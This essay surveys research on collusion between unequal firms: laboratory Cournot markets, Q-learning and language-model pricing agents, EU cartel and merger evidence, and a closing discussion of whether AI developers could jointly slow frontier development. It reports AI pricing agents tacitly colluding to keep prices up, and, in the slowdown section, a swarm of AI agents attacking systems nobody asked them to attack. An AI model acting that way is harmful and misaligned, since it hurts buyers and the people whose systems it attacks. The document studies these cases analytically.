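Martin and colleagues used the market from the bargaining examples, where the price is 91 minus total output. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of seven pairs of unit costs, ranging from 19 for both firms to 1 for one and 37 for the other. They chose the costs so that total output in the static Nash equilibrium was always 48.

The algorithms produced about 40 units in total, slightly more when costs were more unequal, so the price was about 51 instead of 43. Fischer and Normann's participants, in markets from the same set, did not limit their output in this way without communication.

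The algorithms' low output seems to have depended on punishment. When Martin and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory of the last round, output returned to about the static Nash level at every degree of inequality. With memory, neither firm could gain by deviating for one round, given how its rival would respond, in more than 60% of simulations. The low-cost firm could gain in around 15%.

### Are unequal markets more collusive?

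Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal markets are relatively more collusive than equal ones, based on how output compares with the level that maximizes joint profit. With equal costs, that level is 36, so algorithms that produce 40 fall short of full collusion. With costs of 1 and 37, joint profit is highest when the low-cost firm produces 45 alone, so an output of about 40 is lower than full collusion requires.

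Profits support the opposite conclusion. With equal costs, the algorithms earned about 1,275 in total, 11% more than the 1,152 at static Nash. The joint-profit maximum was 1,296, so the degree of collusion was 0.85. With costs of 1 and 37, the joint-profit maximum was 2,025, but the algorithms earned about 1,800, the same as at static Nash, so the degree of collusion was about zero.

Output could fall without raising profit because the low-cost firm, rather than the high-cost firm, made nearly all of the cut, giving up units that cost it only 1 each to make. If total output in the most unequal market was 41, a total profit of 1,800 implies that the low-cost firm produced about 35 units and the high-cost firm about 6, compared with 42 and 6 in the static Nash equilibrium. Mason's estimates for people in mixed pairs, taken at face value, also imply that the low-cost firm cut output and the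 high-cost firm did not.

The same paper states that both firms earned significantly more than at static Nash at every degree of inequality. This cannot be true of the most unequal market if total profit there was no higher than at static Nash. The paper also concludes that the gain in total profit shrinks as inequality grows.

Equal relative gains, the rule that Martin and colleagues found fit the results best, helps to explain the discrepancy. Under this rule, both firms raise their profits by the same percentage above a fallback. The version that comes closest to the simulated total profits uses the most that each firm could earn if its rival produced the maximum of 45 units as the fallback, rather than the static Nash profit. The table shows this version's predictions.

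| Unit costs (low, high) | Static Nash profit | Profit under the rule | Change from static Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 19 | 576, 576 | 648, 648 | +13%, +13% |
| 13, 25 | 900, 324 | 965, 391 | +7%, +21% |
| 7, 31 | 1,296, 144 | 1,335, 198 | +3%, +37% |
| 1, 37 | 1,764, 36 | 1,751, 70 | −1%, +95% |

So firms that gain equally relative to this harsh fallback gain very unequally relative to static Nash. The high-cost firm gains the most, and in the last row the low-cost firm would do slightly better without collusion. When people could talk, high-cost firms also gained at the expense of low-cost ones.

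Much of the research on pricing algorithms began with a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, in which Q-learning algorithms set prices for differentiated products. According to Martin and colleagues, the less efficient firm also gained more relative to static Nash in that study's variation with unequal costs.

Martin and colleagues also ran a second set of markets, in which the low-cost firm's unit cost stayed at 19 and its rival's rose from 19 to 37, so the largest gap was 18 instead of 36. As inequality grew in these markets, the ratio of total profit to static Nash profit barely changed. Moderate inequality thus did little to stop the algorithms from colluding, while extreme inequality made collusion unprofitable for the firms but no less costly for buyers. Neither result shows that inequality makes algorithms more collusive.

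### Are algorithms just more cooperative than people?

Algorithms restrained output when people with unequal costs did not, which could be because algorithms cooperate more than people in general. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like a market where each firm can charge only a high or a low price. Each player earned 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

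People cooperated more than Q-learning algorithms in all 12 combinations of reward and discount factor, and significantly more in eight. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. Algorithms that had explored much more during training cooperated significantly more than people only when the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40, and the difference was only two to four percentage points.

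The players in this game were equal, so the comparison cannot show how inequality affects either group. But it makes a general tendency to cooperate an unlikely explanation for the Cournot results. A better explanation may be that Q-learning algorithms do not need to agree on a fair or obvious division. A human participant has to guess why a rival cut output, while an algorithm only records which outputs were followed by higher profits. Two algorithms can gradually reach a division that is neither fair nor obvious.

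Practice could matter too, because the algorithms faced the same rival for hundreds of thousands of rounds, while most laboratory sessions last a few dozen. In earlier experiments, people with equal costs also colluded more after long practice, but nobody seems to have tested people with unequal costs after similarly long practice.

Algorithms and people also punished defection differently. People often used grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. In the main simulations, algorithms hardly ever learned it. Many learned to cooperate whenever both players had made the same choice in the previous round, so they could return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. The critical discount factors in the earlier examples assume grim trigger, so they may not reliably predict which unequal algorithms will collude. However, grim trigger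 became common when Kasberger and colleagues trained the algorithms with changing partners from a larger group.

### Unequal memory

Algorithms can also differ in how much they remember. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), simulated two Q-learning sellers of the same product that took turns changing their prices. In one treatment, both remembered one period. In the others, one seller remembered one period and its rival remembered none or two periods. Each treatment had 1,000 runs.

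With equal memory, some pairs settled on the monopoly price, some on other fixed prices, and some kept undercutting each other in cycles. With unequal memory, cycles became rarer or disappeared and more pairs settled on fixed prices. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion.

This conclusion is less convincing when one seller has no memory. That seller always charges the same price once it has finished learning, so its rival can undercut it without being punished. If both charge the monopoly price of 0.50, each earns 0.125 per period, but the seller with memory could earn 0.222 by charging 0.33. A stable high price between these two would mean that the seller with memory had failed to learn that undercutting is more profitable, not that the threat of punishment had deterred it.

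Siegieda also warns that averages over many runs can hide quite different outcomes. In the Cournot results, too, average profits close to equal relative gains do not show that individual pairs divided their profits that way.

### Language models with unequal patience, data or size

Recent experiments have replaced Q-learning with language models, which set prices based on written instructions and a record of past rounds. These models can collude within a few hundred rounds. Most of these experiments keep costs equal and vary something else about the sellers.

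Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired sellers controlled by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times. The static Nash price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.92. The table adds the degree of collusion, calculated from average prices.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Degree of collusion |
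|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data and model | 1.80 | 0.7 |
| One patient, one told to consider only current profit | 1.62 | 0.3 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.2 |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 0.7 |

The result for unequal data fits a small change to the condition for collusion. Suppose a firm's rival notices cheating with probability ρ. In the earlier notation, the critical discount factor becomes

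(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − P)].

In the Cournot example at the start, the critical discount factor is 0.53 if the rival always notices cheating and 0.69 if it notices half the time. The better-informed firm therefore has more reason to cheat, because its rival may not notice. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed seller did undercut, charging 1.55 while its rival charged 1.60.

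Pairing models of unequal size hardly lowered the price, although the sellers took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for equal models. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that helped the pair coordinate. It did keep its price steadier early on, but in the run they describe, it later undercut the smaller model, charging about 1.75 against 1.80.

They repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, and report that inequality again weakened collusion. Average prices were 2.31 for equal, patient sellers, 2.00 when patience differed and 2.09 when data differed. But all three are above the joint-profit maximum of 1.92, so the lower prices were more profitable. If both sellers charged the average price, the degree of collusion measured by profit would be 0.14 for the equal pair, 0.96 when patience differed and 0.83 when data differed. The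 evidence is limited to five runs of each, but it does not support the claim that inequality made collusion less successful.

### Who raises the price, and who profits?

Sellers may also use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers and equal costs, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. The models used little or no reasoning. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

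The degree of collusion, measured by profit, was 0.79 when all four sellers used Claude, 0.72 with Gemini, 0.24 with DeepSeek and −0.15 with GPT. The GPT score was negative because prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that sellers lost too many customers, not because they competed hard. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind scored only 0.02, which is better evidence that variety can hinder collusion. However, that difference was significant on only one of two tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

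Some mixed markets were more collusive than the uniform markets would suggest. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached a degree of collusion of 0.73. The Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and came down to 1.85 on average. The DeepSeek sellers settled slightly lower, at 1.79, and earned more. Their degree of collusion was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers across the experiment immediately cut their prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

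Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found a similar pattern between sellers who used language models in different ways. One kind of seller chose a price every period from the full record of both firms' prices. The other used a summary of its own profits to choose probabilities for a range of prices. When the two competed, the seller with the full record could hold a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. Prices stayed above cost even though the products were identical.

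In these mixtures, the seller that keeps the price up earns less than the one that undercuts it. Prices stay high as long as the first seller tolerates the undercutting, much as the big firms in a partial cartel tolerate small outsiders.

Firms can also behave differently when they all use the same language model. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five competing firms, which split into two groups that made different decisions. In a version with six firms, some stayed between the two groups, close to static Nash. The price still stayed above the competitive level.

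The paper calls this intentional tacit collusion because the market would have reached the static Nash equilibrium within six steps if every firm had switched to its most profitable reply. The models were therefore not choosing those replies, but the reason could be either error or restraint. The results also come from only three runs.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues in 2024, which Lee summarises, suggests how unequal costs might help language models to collude. Two firms sold two products, and each had lower costs for one of them. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. The cost differences gave them an obvious way to divide the market, but only because each firm had the lower costs for one product. Under the same division, a firm with higher costs for both products would have had to leave the market.

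## Why do real cartels often contain firms of very different size?

In the laboratory, firms that cannot talk usually collude best when there are only two and they are alike. European merger officials have assumed much the same. But the cartels they prosecute typically have five or six members, and some have one member far larger than the rest. Much of this difference probably arises because the experiments and merger decisions concern tacit collusion, while the prosecuted cartels were explicit.

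### When does the Commission expect tacit collusion?

Tacit collusion is usually legal, so there are no court records of the markets where it occurred. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2010), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (journal version 2011), studied the European Commission's predictions of tacit collusion in merger cases. Among 2,425 merger decisions from 1990 to 2004, they found 62 in which the Commission had seriously considered whether the remaining firms would collude. These mergers affected 386 markets, because merging companies often overlap in several countries or products.

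The Commission objected to likely collusion in 44 of these markets and to dominance by a single firm in another 74. It did not object in the other 268, often because new competitors could easily enter or large buyers could resist. It expected collusion only where two large firms would remain, except in the Airtours merger, where the company won its appeal.

Davies and colleagues then estimated how the decision depended on the market shares of the two largest firms. Their estimates correctly predict 81% of decisions in the markets where entry, buyers and similar factors did not rule out an objection. If the largest firm would have 40% of the market, the estimates predict an objection to collusion when the second-largest would have at least 35%, and an objection to dominance when it would have 12% or less. Between those shares, they predict no objection.

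These results show where officials thought collusion was likely, which may not be where firms actually collude. The results match the experiments fairly well, but officials probably took their view of how equality between firms affects collusion from the same theory that the experiments test. The Commission has also become more cautious. From mid-2004 to 2007 it objected to likely collusion in only four of 334 markets, while its earlier decisions would have implied objections in 21.

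### How unequal are prosecuted cartels?

Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, collected market shares for 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The cartels had a median of five members and an average of six. They compared the shares of the two largest members of each cartel with the pattern in the merger decisions.

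| How the Commission would probably have judged the same shares in a merger | Number of cartels |
|---|---|
| Likely collusion between two similar firms | 5 |
| Dominance by one firm | 11 |
| Neither | 25 |

The 11 cartels in the middle row had members of clearly unequal size. The largest member typically made about half of the cartel's sales, and the next largest 20% or less. The 25 cartels in the last row are weaker evidence of inequality, because a cartel of five equal firms with 20% each would also be in that row. Many of these cartels may differ from the Commission's picture of tacit collusion mainly in having more members.

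Market shares are also an imperfect measure of how unequal firms are, because cartel members may have negotiated them. Unequal pairs negotiated their shares in the chat experiment by Harrington and colleagues.

### Equal firms may not need a cartel

Firms that can collude tacitly have less reason to risk a fine by talking. *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* (Garrod and Olczak, 2016) models the choice between tacit collusion and a cartel for firms with unequal capacities. Each firm knows its own sales but not its rivals' prices or sales. As in Olczak's model of uncertain demand, firms that collude tacitly may therefore start price wars even when no firm has cheated. Members of a cartel can avoid these wars by sharing their sales figures.

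In the model, inequality makes both tacit and explicit collusion harder. But tacit collusion also becomes less profitable as the smallest firm shrinks, so the firms gain more by forming a cartel. Suppose a cartel would earn 100 in total, while two equal firms can earn 90 tacitly and two unequal firms only 60. Forming a cartel then adds 10 for the equal firms and 40 for the unequal ones, so if the expected fine is 20, only the unequal firms gain from it. Prosecutors would then find unequal cartels even though equal firms collude more easily.

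The experiment by Harrington and colleagues gives this idea some support. Compared with no communication, chat raised the average price by about 37 in unequal pairs and about 29 in equal pairs. Equal pairs gained slightly less from chat, but their gain was still large, so tacit collusion was a poor substitute for most of them.

Prosecuted cartels may also be unrepresentative because authorities find some kinds more easily. Richard Posner suggested in 1970 that cartels with a few similar members are harder to detect. However, Garrod and Olczak point out that studies of legal cartels, which had no reason to hide, also contradict the usual view that cartels arise among a few similar firms. Differences in detection are therefore unlikely to fully explain why known cartels often contain firms of very different size.

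The 41 cartels also have no comparison group of markets without cartels. If most markets contain unequal firms, most cartels will too, even if equal firms are more likely to form one.

### Compensating the firms most tempted to cheat

Cartel members can also communicate to arrange compensation for a firm that would otherwise cheat. Many cartels do this by dividing up customers, territories or sales. Petrol stations cannot easily do so, because drivers choose where to fill up. *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers* (Clark and Houde, 2013) uses summaries of wiretapped phone calls to study how petrol retailers in four Quebec cities dealt with this problem. The case involved 64 firms with 128 stations. By September 2012, seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty.

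The firms most tempted to undercut had low costs and few stations, so a price cut would lose them little money on existing sales. Two were large retailers, which also used cheap petrol to attract shoppers to their stores. A chain owned by a refiner also had low costs.

The cartel let these firms raise their prices last. On average, they did so almost two and a half hours after the organizer in Victoriaville and about an hour after in Thetford Mines. Until then, they charged less than most rivals. The refiner's chain could also cut prices first. Clark and Houde estimate that this timing raised the low-cost firms' sales by about 4% in Victoriaville and 6% in the other markets, while other stations lost only about 1% of their sales.

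They then calculated how long a price war the Victoriaville firms would have had to threaten to keep every member from cheating.

| | Weeks needed with delays | Weeks needed without delays |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers prefer some stations, mild price war | 35 | 41 |
| Drivers prefer some stations, severe price war | 15 | 15 |
| Drivers care only about price, mild price war | 144 | 171 |
| Drivers care only about price, severe price war | 67 | 76 |

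The delays made the cartel slightly easier to sustain in three of the four cases. They may not have been purely compensation. The refiner's chain had promised since 1996 to have the lowest prices in each neighbourhood, so it would have wanted to raise its prices last anyway.

The Quebec evidence partly supports the theory that efficient firms are hard to keep in an agreement, since the low-cost firms received the concessions. But small firms started both episodes of cheating that Clark and Houde document. In Mason and colleagues' experiment, the smaller firm always had higher costs, but a real firm can be small and have low costs. Evidence that efficient firms are hard to keep in an agreement therefore doesn't show that large firms are.

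### Who pays for organizing the cartel?

A single price increase in Victoriaville took 65 phone calls on average. Someone had to spend time on those calls and accept a greater risk of being caught. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, argue that when collusion takes such effort and risk, moderate inequality between firms can favour it more than equality does.

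In their model, the largest and most efficient firm has to pay the whole cost of organizing the cartel. In the following hypothetical example, organizing costs 12 per period, and a small firm will cheat unless it earns at least 3 more from collusion than from competition.

| | Gain to the large firm before organizing costs | Gain to the small firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firms | 10 | 10 | Neither firm will pay to organize |
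| Moderate inequality | 15 | 5 | The cartel holds |
| Great inequality | 19 | 1 | The small firm cheats |

The result depends on how the firms divide the gains. In an earlier version, *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy* (2007), the result holds if the firms maximize their joint profit or raise their prices by the same amount. If they keep their market shares constant, the large firm gains less as inequality grows, and equality is again most favourable to collusion. Equal firms could also solve the problem by sharing the cost, but the model does not allow this.

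Ganslandt and colleagues give the example of a European cartel in insulated heating pipes. According to the Commission, the engineering company ABB led the cartel and pressed other firms to join. It also tried to eliminate an outsider, Powerpipe, partly by luring away key employees with exceptionally high salaries. Only a large firm could easily afford such a campaign, and the other members benefited without paying for it.

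It is less clear how common this is. Davies and De, in *Ringleaders in larger number, asymmetric cartels*, found that among 89 European cartels, ringleaders were more likely in those with many members of unequal size. But only about a quarter of the cartels had a ringleader, according to a summary in Riley's *Unit 3 Micro* (2013). The pattern also fits the opposite interpretation, that unequal firms find it hard to collude and therefore need a leader. In Victoriaville, the organizer had one of the larger networks, with four of the 25 stations, but was not among the low-cost firms that received concessions.

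If Ganslandt and colleagues are right, blocking a merger that would create equal firms could make collusion more likely, because the companies might instead choose a merger that leaves them moderately unequal.

### OPEC's quotas in 1982 and 1983

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of governments, so competition law did not stop it from setting quotas openly. In the early 1980s, it tried to support the oil price while new supplies arrived from the North Sea and elsewhere. Mason compares its largest producer, Saudi Arabia, with two smaller ones. The figures are in millions of barrels a day.

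| | Quota, 1982 | Output, 1982 | Quota, 1983 | Output, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.65 | 6.96 | 5.00 | Within quota |
| Iran | 1.20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Venezuela | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.85 |

In 1982, Iran produced twice its quota and Venezuela exceeded its quota by 30%. OPEC then doubled Iran's quota and raised Venezuela's by 12%. Saudi Arabia's share of the three countries' combined quota fell from 74% to 55%. Iran and Venezuela still exceeded their new quotas, but only by 2% and 11%.

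Mason sees this as an example of small producers undermining cooperation, as the high-cost firms may have done in the 1992 experiment. Small producers have less reason to worry about the price. If an extra million barrels a day lowered the price by $1 a barrel, Saudi Arabia would lose about $7 million a day on the oil it was already selling, whereas Iran would lose only $1.2 million a day if it had been keeping to its 1982 quota.

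But the quotas may have mattered more than size. In the Cournot example with unequal costs, either firm could be harder to keep in an agreement, depending on which got the worse deal. Iran nearly complied once its quota matched its output. Venezuela's new quota was still well below its previous output, and it exceeded its quota by more than Iran did.

Saudi Arabia's low output is not clear evidence of restraint either. When other members sell more than their quotas, buyers need less Saudi oil at the agreed price, so some of the shortfall may have been lost sales. Iran was also at war with Iraq and urgently needed revenue. With figures for only three members over two years, we cannot separate these explanations.

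Oil quotas in Texas also favoured small producers. During the Great Depression, the large oil companies could not stop smaller ones from producing more than the large companies wanted, so they asked the government for help. The state's regulator, the Texas Railroad Commission, then set the quotas. In Mason's theory, the most restrictive agreement favours the large producer. The Texas and OPEC quotas did the opposite, perhaps because small producers could do more damage by refusing to cooperate than the theory allows for.

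### Does equality still help firms collude?

The cartel evidence is consistent with the finding that equal firms collude more easily when they cannot talk. The Quebec retailers needed frequent phone calls and special treatment for some members, and OPEC had to revise its quotas. Similar firms could probably have colluded with less communication and adjustment. The experiments with chat also suggest that talking removes much of the disadvantage of unequal firms, at least when there are large gains to divide.

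The claim that inequality between firms hinders collusion is much weaker when the collusion is explicit. Unequal firms have formed many cartels, and the organizing cost in Ganslandt and colleagues' model could even give them an advantage. We cannot tell from the prosecuted cases whether inequality makes a cartel more or less likely, because there is no comparison group.

Field evidence on tacit collusion between unequal firms is even scarcer. Davies and colleagues suggest studying mergers that the Commission allowed but that left firms almost similar enough for it to expect collusion. If prices later rose faster in those markets than in comparable ones, the Commission's view of tacit collusion may have been too narrow.

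Some authorities search for hidden cartels by screening industries for features that theory associates with collusion, such as a small number of similar firms. Garrod and Olczak warn that this could lead them to overlook the markets where firms have most to gain from a cartel.

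## Could a leading AI developer and its followers sustain mutual restraint?

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed proposals for the industry to slow down together. Like firms in the market experiments, each company might be better off if all held back but could lose ground by holding back alone. The companies are also unequal, which in laboratory markets usually made restraint harder for firms that could not talk. However, the AI companies would be slowing research rather than cutting output, and a catastrophe could harm them along with everyone else. Models of AI races differ on whether a clear lead makes restraint easier, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much the leader would lose by slowing down.

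### What the companies have offered

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Vanderpool notes on Substack that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

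In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

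Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits, but called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

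Anthropic has also said, in a statement quoted in Lawfare, that it expects to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its own adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. These conditional commitments resemble the strategy behind the critical discount factor, in which each firm colludes as long as all the others do. But they cannot start a slowdown if every company waits for another to go first.

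On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei assumes that the United States leads China. Outsiders cannot easily judge the size of either lead because companies often have stronger models than those they have released.

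### Would a joint slowdown break competition law?

AI customers pay partly for better models, so a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to give them less. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, Felstead (2025) lists output restrictions, market allocation and information sharing among possible antitrust concerns, and surveys reforms that would give cooperation on safety a legal safe harbour.

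Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements soon became evidence in a lawsuit, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on September 18. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, reducing the value of paid subscriptions. According to Vanderpool, the complaint relies largely on the replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made on the day Amodei's essay appeared, and also cites the employees' July statement.

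The line between tacit and explicit collusion is hard to draw for mutual restraint among AI developers. A company that slows down because it expects its rivals to follow has not made an agreement, but public promises to match each other come closer to one. These promises resemble the price announcements that Harrington and colleagues tested, which rarely led unequal pairs of firms to charge the same price. The companies may therefore be taking a legal risk by using a form of communication that is too weak to sustain restraint.

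AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. But the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together in a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

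Legal uncertainty may discourage even modest cooperation. An article in Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. The Justice Department already weighs the benefits and harms of some joint standards instead of banning them outright, but a court might not accept a limit on research speed as a safety standard.

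### What would have to carry over from markets

In the 1992 Cournot experiment by Mason and colleagues, pairs with unequal costs stayed close to the static Nash equilibrium, probably because they had no obvious way to divide a cut in output. AI developers would face the same problem if they wanted different amounts of restraint and had no obvious rule for choosing between them. Suppose the leader uses 10 units of computing power for research and its follower uses 6. Cutting both by half would preserve the leader's relative advantage, while capping both at 6 would slow only the leader. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing on a single standard, such as a safety test that every new model must pass.

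In Fonseca and Normann's two-firm market with unequal capacities, the large firm was hard to punish because many buyers had no other seller. A leading AI developer would be similarly hard to punish if most of its customers would stay even when its rivals raced, perhaps because those rivals lacked computing power. But a follower that races also raises the risk of catastrophe, which the leader cannot escape. This makes the threat of racing more serious, although the follower may be reluctant to carry it out because racing would endanger it too.

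Followers may also reject a slowdown that keeps them as far behind as they are now. In laboratory markets where sellers could chat, high-cost sellers often got more than half of the sales, and Iran kept much closer to its OPEC quota after the quota doubled. AI followers would act similarly only if they cared about the gap itself or expected it to hurt them more later. They might then slow down only if the leader let them catch up, and a leader that considers itself the most careful developer would be reluctant to do that.

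In Gomez-Martinez's market, small firms could earn more by undercutting a partial cartel than by joining it. A developer outside a slowdown would likewise gain if it could keep advancing without the leaders' help. Chinese companies are the obvious example. Amodei wants to keep American export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Those controls could limit what Chinese companies gain by staying outside, much as small capacities limited outsiders' gains in the experiment. Outsiders that mostly imitate the leading models would gain less, because they would soon run out of new work to copy.

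Chat helped unequal pairs collude in Harrington and colleagues' experiment, and the petrol cartel in Quebec compensated low-cost members by letting them raise their prices last. Talking would help AI developers similarly only if they could legally discuss exact limits and check whether others kept to them. A leader could compensate its followers with computing power or access to research, but it would lose out if this also helped them overtake it.

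A merger between the leader and a rival would remove one competitor but make the remaining firms less equal. When two of three equal firms merged in Fonseca and Normann's comparison, these effects roughly cancelled out, and the price did not change significantly. The merged AI company might slow down in its own interest because its two parts would no longer be racing each other. But the remaining follower might have less power to punish it, and might abandon restraint because it was so far behind. The market result applies to AI only if this imbalance hinders restraint about as much as the loss of a competitor helps it.

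### Do weaker players cooperate less outside markets?

In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), 54 students in Bonn played a prisoner's dilemma for 40 periods with the same partner. A player with high payoffs earned 12 if both cooperated, 6 if both defected, 18 by defecting alone and 0 by cooperating alone. A player with low payoffs earned two-thirds as much in each case.

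| Pair | Share of choices that were cooperative | Pairs, out of nine, with over 20 periods of unbroken mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both with high payoffs | 59% | 4 |
| Both with low payoffs | 70% | 7 |
| One of each | 39% | 1 |

The difference is barely significant when both kinds of equal pair are pooled (one-sided p = 0.047). Inequality alone seems to have reduced cooperation, as it did when Argenton and colleagues introduced a slight cost difference in Cournot markets. A stronger temptation to defect cannot explain the difference, since the critical discount factor is 0.50 for every player in every pair.

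The weaker player broke off mutual cooperation nine times and the stronger player twice. After mutual defection, the stronger player tried to cooperate 28 times and the weaker player 11 times. These counts come from only a few pairs, however, and overall cooperation rates were similar, at 37% for weaker players and 41% for stronger ones.

The older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review give some further support. Sheposh and Gallo found in 1973 that weaker players cooperated 25% of the time and stronger players 37%. In a 1999 experiment by Andreoni and Varian, the rates were 17% and 29%. Croson, also in 1999, found less cooperation under inequality but no significant difference between the two roles. Talley reported in 1974 that full information about payoffs raised cooperation between equal players and lowered it between unequal ones. Mason and Phillips later found a similar pattern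 in Cournot markets.

Some participants in Bonn wanted equal earnings. A pair could have averaged 9 each if the stronger player had always cooperated and the weaker player had defected every fourth period, but no pair found this pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 periods, which gave the stronger player 9 and the weaker player 6 on average. Both would have earned more from steady cooperation.

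Inequality can also help when players contribute to a shared benefit. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2019) studies players who differ in how much they can give and how productive their contributions are. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation in its model. But in its experiment, groups did best when the most productive players also had the most to give, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had more. A leading AI developer would fit the favourable case if its restraint reduced the danger most and it was also best able to bear the losses from slowing down.

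### How much can one developer achieve alone?

Gan models three equal AI labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

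A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Labs following a common rule would accept the delay for only 0.25%, because none of them would lose ground to another.

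| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab follows the common rule | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | – | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

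If only one lab holds back, risk falls only about a quarter as much as it would under the common rule, even though the lab's rivals slow down somewhat in response. The last row suggests that a merger could reduce racing. But that row is for two equal labs, each with the same computing power as before, so it leaves out the larger leader that a merger would create.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence of how strongly real companies want to race. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The model's labs are also equal, so its results don't apply directly to a leader. A leader's restraint might achieve more than another lab's, because the most capable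 models may be the most dangerous, or less, because rivals could overtake it.

### Does a clear lead make it easier to slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two unequal firms that can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities can grow at full speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

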